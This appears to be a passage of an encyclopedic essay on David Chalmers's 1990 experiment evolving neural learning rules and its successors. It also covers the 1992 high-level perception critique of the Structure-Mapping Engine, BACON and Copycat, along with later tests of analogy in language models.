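Chalmers knew the formula included the delta rule when he chose it, and admitted that this was "not, of course, entirely coincidental". He argued that a very simple rule is enough for single-layer networks, so he could include the delta rule without rigging the search too much.

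Evolving more complex rules would need a more expressive code. Backpropagation, for example, uses errors passed back from later layers, which no combination of a, o, t and w can express. Chalmers thought that evolving it would require either a very complex code or a simple one designed to include it. This problem is worst when nobody knows what a good rule looks like, which is also when the search would be most useful. As a possible solution, he suggested John Koza's new method of genetic programming, which recombines tree-shaped formulas that can grow as complex as necessary.

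Chalmers acknowledged that his methods "have not given much insight into learning itself". The delta rule and backpropagation already worked well for learning with a teacher, and he did not expect evolution to improve on them much.

### Experiments that followed

According to the survey *Born to Learn* (2017), Fontanari and Meir applied Chalmers's approach in 1991 to networks whose weights could take only two values, and they too rediscovered a learning rule that people had designed.

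In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, first published in 1992, Baxter (2025) calls Chalmers's experiment the "logical precursor" of his own. Baxter evolved the layout of the network together with the learning rule, as Chalmers had suggested. All five of his main runs produced Hebb's rule, which strengthens a connection when the two units it joins are in the same state. His code allowed only 16 rules, so finding a layout that worked was the harder part. Baxter's first environments were also too narrow, and the networks could learn only if the tasks came in the same order as during evolution. He solved this by varying the order and timing.

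Orchard and Wang, in *The Evolution of a Generalized Neural Learning Rule*, call Chalmers's experiment the earliest they know of in which a learning rule evolved. They point out that his networks had only one layer of connections and no feedback. They replaced his formula with a small neural network that calculated each weight change, and put simulated animals in an arena to look for food. Each animal's sense of direction was off by a fixed angle that differed between animals. Animals with fixed weights did very well at a few angles and badly at most others, while animals with the evolved learning rule did equally well at every angle tested, without a teacher telling them the right move.

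### The search for reinforcement-learning rules

Chalmers thought genetic search had better prospects in reinforcement learning, where the learner gets a score for what it does but never sees the right answer. The algorithms known for it in 1990 were less successful than backpropagation, and he considered it "not impossible" that a search would find new ones.

In 2025 Oh and colleagues released DiscoRL, a system that automatically discovers reinforcement-learning rules from the experience of many learning agents. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that DiscoRL's rule Disco103 matches or surpasses rules designed by people on Atari video games and two other game benchmarks, Procgen and Crafter.

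DiscoRL reached Chalmers's goal by a different method. It calculates how a small change to the rule would affect the agents' performance and adjusts the rule accordingly, whereas Chalmers bred rules from bit strings. DiscoRL's rule is itself a neural network, so nobody can read it as a formula like 4a(t − o). The search is also much larger. *GREMLIN* (2026), which repeats the procedure on a small scale, puts the training behind one DiscoRL rule at about 34.2 billion steps of play across 57 Atari games. One of Chalmers's runs trained at most 800,000 tiny networks, for ten passes each.

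*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to what Chalmers proposed. It keeps the network's layout and the training procedure fixed and evolves only the learning rule. Each candidate rule is working program code, which can express far more than a set of ten coefficients can.

The problem of coding has changed with newer methods. Earlier searches described in *RLDISCOVER* (2026) assembled algorithms from a fixed library of operations, so their designers still limited in advance which algorithms could be found, much as Chalmers had. *RLDISCOVER* uses a language model to rewrite the source code of complete reinforcement-learning programs. This removes most of those limits but still introduces prior knowledge, because language models learn from text that describes many existing algorithms. The similarity to Chalmers's proposal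 doesn't show that he influenced this research, and the earliest search for algorithms that *RLDISCOVER* lists is from 2018.

### Evolution in the papers of 2010 and 2023

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses evolution to argue that people will be able to build AI at least as intelligent as humans. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. He grants that someone could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed enormous luck or a history too complex to reproduce.

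Chalmers also thinks human-level AI might come about through artificial evolution, as well as through brain emulation, programming by hand or machine learning. He argues more broadly that human-level AI would soon lead to something more intelligent, which requires a method that people can keep improving. He thinks evolution and learning both qualify, because people can improve the algorithm or run the process for longer. But he notes that optimistic predictions about artificial evolution, like those about other approaches, had ended in disappointment.

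He also worries about the values that evolved systems would have. A designer can write goals directly into some programs but can influence an evolved system only through the starting point, the algorithm and what the process selects for. He doubts that systems shaped by competition to reproduce would put human interests ahead of their own, though selecting for certain kinds of action would give people some control.

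Chalmers says he first became interested in these ideas as a student, but he doesn't mention the experiment. The bibliography lists a "Chalmers 1990", but this is an unrelated piece on Cartesian dualism.

Chalmers uses evolution as an analogy in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023). Some critics say that language models only process the statistics of text and have no model of the world, which many theories require for consciousness. Chalmers replies that the critics confuse what training rewards with what the trained system does. Natural selection selects only for fitness, but it produced sight and flight because they improve fitness. Similarly, training rewards a language model only for predicting text accurately, but an internal model of the New York subway would help a great deal in predicting conversations about it. The analogy can't settle whether today's systems contain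 such models, which he says is a question for experiments.

He does not cite the 1990 experiment here either, although it would have made a good small example. Selection rewarded only low error on 20 tasks, but it produced a rule that could learn others. The experiment also suggests that the analogy depends on selecting for more than one task, since selection on a single task produced a rule almost useless for anything else.

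## The critique of the Structure-Mapping Engine

"High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy", a 1992 paper by Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter, argues that AI programs credited with analogies or scientific discoveries often start from descriptions a person has prepared, and that preparing them is the hard part. Chalmers had faced a related problem when he evolved learning rules in 1990, and he knew that the way he coded the rules limited what the search could find.

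These programs leave out what Chalmers and his co-authors called high-level perception, which is making sense of a situation in terms of concepts. Low-level perception detects edges or movement, while high-level perception includes noticing that someone sounds sad, or understanding one political scandal by comparing it with an earlier one. High-level perception is flexible, since the same facts can look quite different in another context. The main target of their critique was the Structure-Mapping Engine (SME), a program that finds analogies according to a theory by the psychologist Dedre Gentner.

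### How SME compares the solar system with the atom

In Gentner's theory, an analogy depends on relations between things and not on what the things look like. SME, which Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner (1989) describe in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, receives two lists of statements, one about a familiar situation and one about a situation to be understood. One of their examples is Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the hydrogen atom with the solar system. In simplified form, the lists look like this:

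| Solar system | Atom |
|---|---|
| The sun attracts the planet | The nucleus attracts the electron |
| The planet revolves around the sun | The electron revolves around the nucleus |
| The sun's mass is greater than the planet's | The nucleus's mass is greater than the electron's |
| The sun's temperature is greater than the planet's | |
| The attraction and the difference in mass cause the planet to revolve | |

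SME first collects candidate matches. Relations can match only if they are identical, so "attracts" can match "attracts" but not "revolves around". Different quantities, such as mass and temperature, can match if they appear in the same relation. The statement about the nucleus's greater mass can therefore match the one about the sun's greater mass or the one about its greater temperature. SME matches objects by their roles, pairing the sun with the nucleus because both do the attracting.

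SME then combines the candidates under two constraints. Each item can have only one partner, so the nucleus's mass cannot match both the sun's mass and its temperature. Matching statements must also have matching parts, so if SME pairs the two statements about revolving, it must also pair the planet with the electron and the sun with the nucleus.

Several consistent interpretations may remain, and SME scores them. In the solar system, one causal statement connects mass, attraction and revolving, while the difference in temperature is connected to nothing. SME gives higher scores to large connected systems, partly because each matched relation passes 80 percent of its support to the matches between its parts. Gentner calls this preference "systematicity", a different use of the word from Fodor and Pylyshyn's. When SME compared flowing water with flowing heat, the interpretation based on pressure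 and temperature scored 5.99. One based on the width of the water containers scored 3.94, and one that matched water with coffee because both are liquids with flat tops scored 2.44.

Finally, SME carries over connected statements that have no counterpart in the atom. It infers that the attraction and the difference in mass cause the electron to revolve. This is only a guess, which other programs must test.

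### What the programmers had already done

The critique also covered BACON, a program by Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues that rediscovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion. BACON is given each planet's distance from the sun (D) and the time it takes to orbit (P), and looks for a combination that stays constant. If two quantities rise together, it tries dividing them, and if one rises as the other falls, it tries multiplying them. With the Earth's values set at 1, Jupiter has a D of 5.2 and a P of 11.86. Both are larger than the Earth's, so BACON tries D/P, which falls to 0.44. Because D rises as D/P falls, it multiplies them to get D²/P, which rises to 2.28. It then multiplies D/P by D²/P to get D³/P², which is 1 for both planets, as Kepler's law predicts.

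Kepler, however, had many kinds of data and many ways to interpret them, not just two columns of numbers, and much of his achievement was finding out which quantities mattered. Chalmers and his co-authors accused BACON's designers of "20-20 hindsight". Morrison and Dietrich (1995), who defend SME in *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception*, think the charge against BACON is fair, since its creators did claim that it made discoveries. They say any beginning physics student should be able to work out the law from the same data BACON had.

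Critics of SME argue that its results depend on many small choices in how someone writes its input descriptions. One can describe a red block with a property, "red", or with a quantity, "colour", whose value is red. The two are logically equivalent, but Falkenhainer and colleagues acknowledge that SME treats them differently. *Structure-Mapping vs. High-level Perception* (Desai 1997), a reply to Morrison and Dietrich by a computer scientist at Indiana, gives another example. For SME to compare heat with water, heat must be described as an object that flows from the coffee to an ice cube. For "coffee is like a drug", heat should be described as a mere property of the coffee, which SME can ignore. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter concluded that SME's programmers had, at least partly, written the descriptions with particular analogies in mind.

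SME's designers, Forbus, Gentner and colleagues, answered the critique in *Analogy just looks like high level perception* (1998). They point out that SME's descriptions usually contain irrelevant and misleading facts, and that other programs had produced some of the descriptions for other purposes. Before the critique appeared, the 1989 paper had reported that SME compared water and heat better when given complex descriptions from a physics simulation than when given many handwritten ones. This is a good answer to the charge of tailoring, at least where a program wrote the descriptions.

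Forbus and colleagues accept that SME's results are sensitive to how situations are described. They regard a description as one person's way of seeing a situation at one time, so a different description should give a different result. In one of their examples, SME can't match "Fred is louder than Gina" with "Bruno is bigger than Peewee", but it can if both use the relation "greater", applied to loudness in one case and size in the other. They prefer to have a program rewrite descriptions that almost match, and they suspect that children learn to do something similar. Four-year-olds did no better than chance at matching black-grey-black with big-little-big, but they could learn to see the similarity after intensive practice or after learning a word such as "symmetry". In proposing this, Forbus and colleagues concede part of the critique, because a description may then have to change during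 the comparison.

### The argument against a representation module

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter anticipated the defence that SME only has to compare descriptions, and that a separate "representation module" could produce them from raw situations. They argued that such a module is impossible even in principle.

Chalmers and his coauthors used the example of DNA. Someone who compares DNA to a zipper thinks of two strands that can separate, while someone who compares it to the source code of a computer program thinks of information that a cell translates into proteins. A person may have one rich description of DNA in long-term memory, but each comparison draws on a different part of it. A module that ran before the comparison would have no basis for selecting the right part. It could pass on the whole description, but then the mapping program would have to find what was relevant, which they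 thought existing programs could not do without a radical redesign. They concluded that perception and mapping must influence each other continually, and that any modular approach would ultimately fail.

Forbus and colleagues accept the influence but reject the conclusion. They note that breathing and blood circulation depend heavily on each other, yet biologists still learn a great deal by studying them separately. They also cite an experiment in which Douglas Medin and colleagues showed people an ambiguous, hand-like figure. People who compared it with a three-pronged figure said that both had three prongs, while those who compared it with a four-pronged figure said that both had four.

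The experiment supports the critique's premise, since the comparison changed what people saw. But a system with separate parts could produce the same result. Its vision module might first detect some bumps without classifying them, then check for three prongs after a comparison with the three-pronged figure. The argument from DNA therefore counts against a module that finishes before the mapping starts, but not against two modules that take turns.

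### How Copycat solves a letter puzzle

The critics' alternative was Copycat, a program by Hofstadter and Melanie Mitchell that describes situations and compares them at the same time. It solves puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does xyz change to?"

Copycat receives only the three strings. Many small procedures, called codelets, then search for structure. Some detect that b follows a in the alphabet, some propose correspondences between letters in different strings, and some propose a rule for the change. A likely rule is "replace the rightmost letter with its successor". This rule fails on xyz because z has no successor in Copycat's alphabet.

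The failure raises a number called the temperature, which makes Copycat's choices more random, and codelets break up parts of the descriptions built so far. Copycat may now identify a as the first letter of the alphabet and z as the last. If it pairs them, it reads abc forwards from a and xyz backwards from z. Three concepts then "slip" into their opposites: first becomes last, successor becomes predecessor, and rightmost becomes leftmost. The rule becomes "replace the leftmost letter with its predecessor", and the answer is wyz.

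Different runs can produce different answers, including the duller xyd. Copycat arrived at the description of xyz as a string that runs backwards by comparing xyz with abc and getting stuck. This matters for the critique because nobody gave the program that description.

### The case against Copycat

Forbus and colleagues make the same charge of hand-coding against Copycat, whose designers decided in advance which concepts may slip into which, how easily, and how strongly each concept resists slipping. Burns (1995), reviewing Hofstadter's book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*, also notes that the designer writes the codelets beforehand.

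Copycat's concepts were also hand-coded, but its designers wrote one set for all the letter puzzles, whereas critics complained that SME's programmers prepared a description for a particular analogy. Still, Copycat can only make the slippages on its list. Suppose abc changes to abd, and the question is whether Mercury, Venus, Earth should change to Mercury, Venus, Mars or to Mercury, Venus, Jupiter. SME could align the order of the letters with the order of the planets if it had descriptions of both. Copycat could do so only if someone had programmed it beforehand to let "closer to the sun" slip into "earlier in the alphabet".

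Copycat also cannot recall earlier problems or learn from the ones it solves. Forbus and colleagues consider these serious omissions because people often understand a new situation by recalling an old one. Hofstadter's group later worked on the first omission. According to the Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition's *FARG Research Overview*, Hofstadter and James Marshall developed Metacat from 1993 to 1998 and gave it a memory for episodes and the ability to monitor its own behaviour.

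Copycat's perception is also limited. It receives letters as symbols, without their shapes, so it couldn't notice that b and p look alike when flipped. Mitchell herself, in her 1993 book on the program, separated the parts that build descriptions from the parts that compare them. If Copycat is meant to show that the two processes are inseparable, her division makes that harder to argue.

### PHINEAS and the size of the problems

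The main counterexample in the 1998 reply is PHINEAS, a program by Brian Falkenhainer that uses SME to learn physics. In one test, PHINEAS received a description of how temperatures change when someone puts a hot brick into cold water. It had no theory of heat, so it searched its stored examples and found one in which liquid flows between two containers until the pressures are equal. SME matched temperature with pressure, and PHINEAS proposed a new process in which something flows from the brick to the water.

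The proposal had gaps, such as what the heat flows through. PHINEAS's stored knowledge included the facts that a path for liquid is a kind of connection and that an object immersed in water touches the water, so the program used contact as the path for heat. It kept alternating between mapping and checking against its stored knowledge until it had a theory precise enough to test, then simulated the theory to see whether it explained the original temperatures.

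PHINEAS is a counterexample to the claim that a system with a separate mapping module can't build new descriptions. The critics had reason to know about it, because they cited the 1989 paper on SME, which discusses it. But PHINEAS starts with a description of the behaviour in suitable physical terms, rather than perceiving the bricks and water itself. Forbus and colleagues also admit that the way it finds old examples is its least psychologically plausible part.

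Chalmers and his co-authors had also said that SME and similar programs use very small descriptions. In reply, Forbus and colleagues counted the relations in the first published examples for Copycat and PHINEAS. The Copycat example, in which abc changes to abd and ijk must change in the same way, has 15 relations among 9 objects. The PHINEAS example, which is about heat, has 88 relations among 11 objects. Across their whole domains, Copycat has 26 kinds of relation and PHINEAS has 174.

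The count refutes the complaint about size, though the researchers who made it call it only a rough measure of complexity. It is little evidence of whether a person or the program selected the relations. A person could prepare 88 relations to suit an analogy, and a program could find 15 by itself after rejecting many others.

### Whether the two sides disagree

Morrison and Dietrich think the dispute is a mistake. Gentner takes a "horizontal" view, looking for what analogies in all subjects have in common once a mind has formed its descriptions. Hofstadter's group takes a "vertical" view, following a single analogy from raw material to finished description. On this reading, SME models how people understand an analogy they are given, and Copycat comes closer to modelling how they think of one. The critics had written that SME "is said to discover" the analogy between atom and solar system.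 Forbus and colleagues deny claiming this, because discovery would include thinking of the solar system in the first place.

Desai replies that understanding a given analogy raises the same problem. To understand "Life is a journey", a person has to decide which of the many facts about life and journeys to consider. A description of life that suits this sentence probably won't suit "Life is a bed of roses". If the programmer supplies the right description each time, the programmer has already done most of the understanding. This argument convincingly shows a limit on what SME explains, but it doesn't show that the two theories are incompatible, because a theory of mapping can be correct without explaining how the descriptions arise.

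French continued to defend the stronger claim in a 1997 paper, "When Coffee Cups Are Like Old Elephants, or Why Representation Modules Don't Make Sense". If almost any two things can be alike in some context, no description written in advance can include every feature that might matter. That is a problem for a module that runs once and stops, but PHINEAS can return to its descriptions during the comparison.

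The two groups also wanted different things from a model. Hofstadter asked why anyone would perfect a model of "lackluster intellects" instead of "sparkling minds", and thought conversations with a few friends could show whether a program's answers were plausible. Forbus and colleagues preferred experiments on people with no stake in the result, because a researcher who relies on friends has trouble finding out when he is wrong.

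### Analogies in language models

Chalmers and his co-authors predicted that hand-coded, rigid representations would "prove to be a dead end". This prediction has held up well. A language model can explain how an atom resembles the solar system without anyone writing a list of relations for it. It forms its own distributed representations, which change with the surrounding text, much as Chalmers and his co-authors had argued representations should. Language models can also compare things from almost any two subjects, which Copycat could not do.

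Researchers have tested large language models on Copycat's puzzles. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 often did as well as people or better. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, Copycat's co-author, then changed the puzzles, for example by reordering the alphabet. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that people still did well on the simple puzzles while the scores of GPT models fell sharply. Webb and colleagues answered in the same year that models could solve such variants if allowed to write and run code. This suggests that some of the failures came from trouble counting through an unfamiliar alphabet rather than from an inability to see the analogy. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in all of these tests.

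Evidence on whether building a description and mapping it are separate processes has to come from inside the models, since success on the puzzles does not settle the question. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yukang Yang and colleagues studied how models continue simple patterns, such as one in which the third item repeats the first. They found that earlier layers turn the items into something like abstract variables, middle layers predict which variable comes next, and later layers retrieve the item that belongs to it. If this holds for richer analogies, one network can build its own descriptions and still have parts that do different jobs, which would support both the critics' objection to hand-coding and the SME designers' view that the two processes are separable.

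A language model has to select what is relevant in a way that SME did not, because the same words can support many analogies. This is true even if text counts as a prepared description, since people have already decided what to call an object and what to mention.

### Thought without senses

In "Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?" (2023), Chalmers argues that there could be "pure thinkers", beings that think without any capacity to sense, though he accepts that they would be limited in what they could think about. He argues that a lack of senses is not enough to show that language models don't think, but he does not argue that they do.

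This is mostly compatible with the 1992 paper, even though that paper put perception at the centre of thought and said that any model of high-level perception must rest on low-level perception. The authors used "high-level perception" to mean more than sensing. The Center for Research on Concepts and Cognition describes it as a kind of seeing that "transcends any traditional 'sensory modality'", and one of its examples is recognising a mess in a friend's romantic relationship. A pure thinker could do something similar by noticing that a mathematical problem has the same structure as an earlier one.

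Copycat supports the same reading. It has no senses and receives its letters as ready-made symbols, yet Chalmers, French and Hofstadter presented it as a model of high-level perception. Their remark about low-level perception makes most sense as a claim about modelling how people perceive the real world. They considered that too difficult at the time and used letter puzzles to avoid it. If they meant that all thought needs a sensory base, Chalmers has since rejected that view. Otherwise the two papers are compatible, because a mind could need to build its own descriptions without needing eyes or ears.
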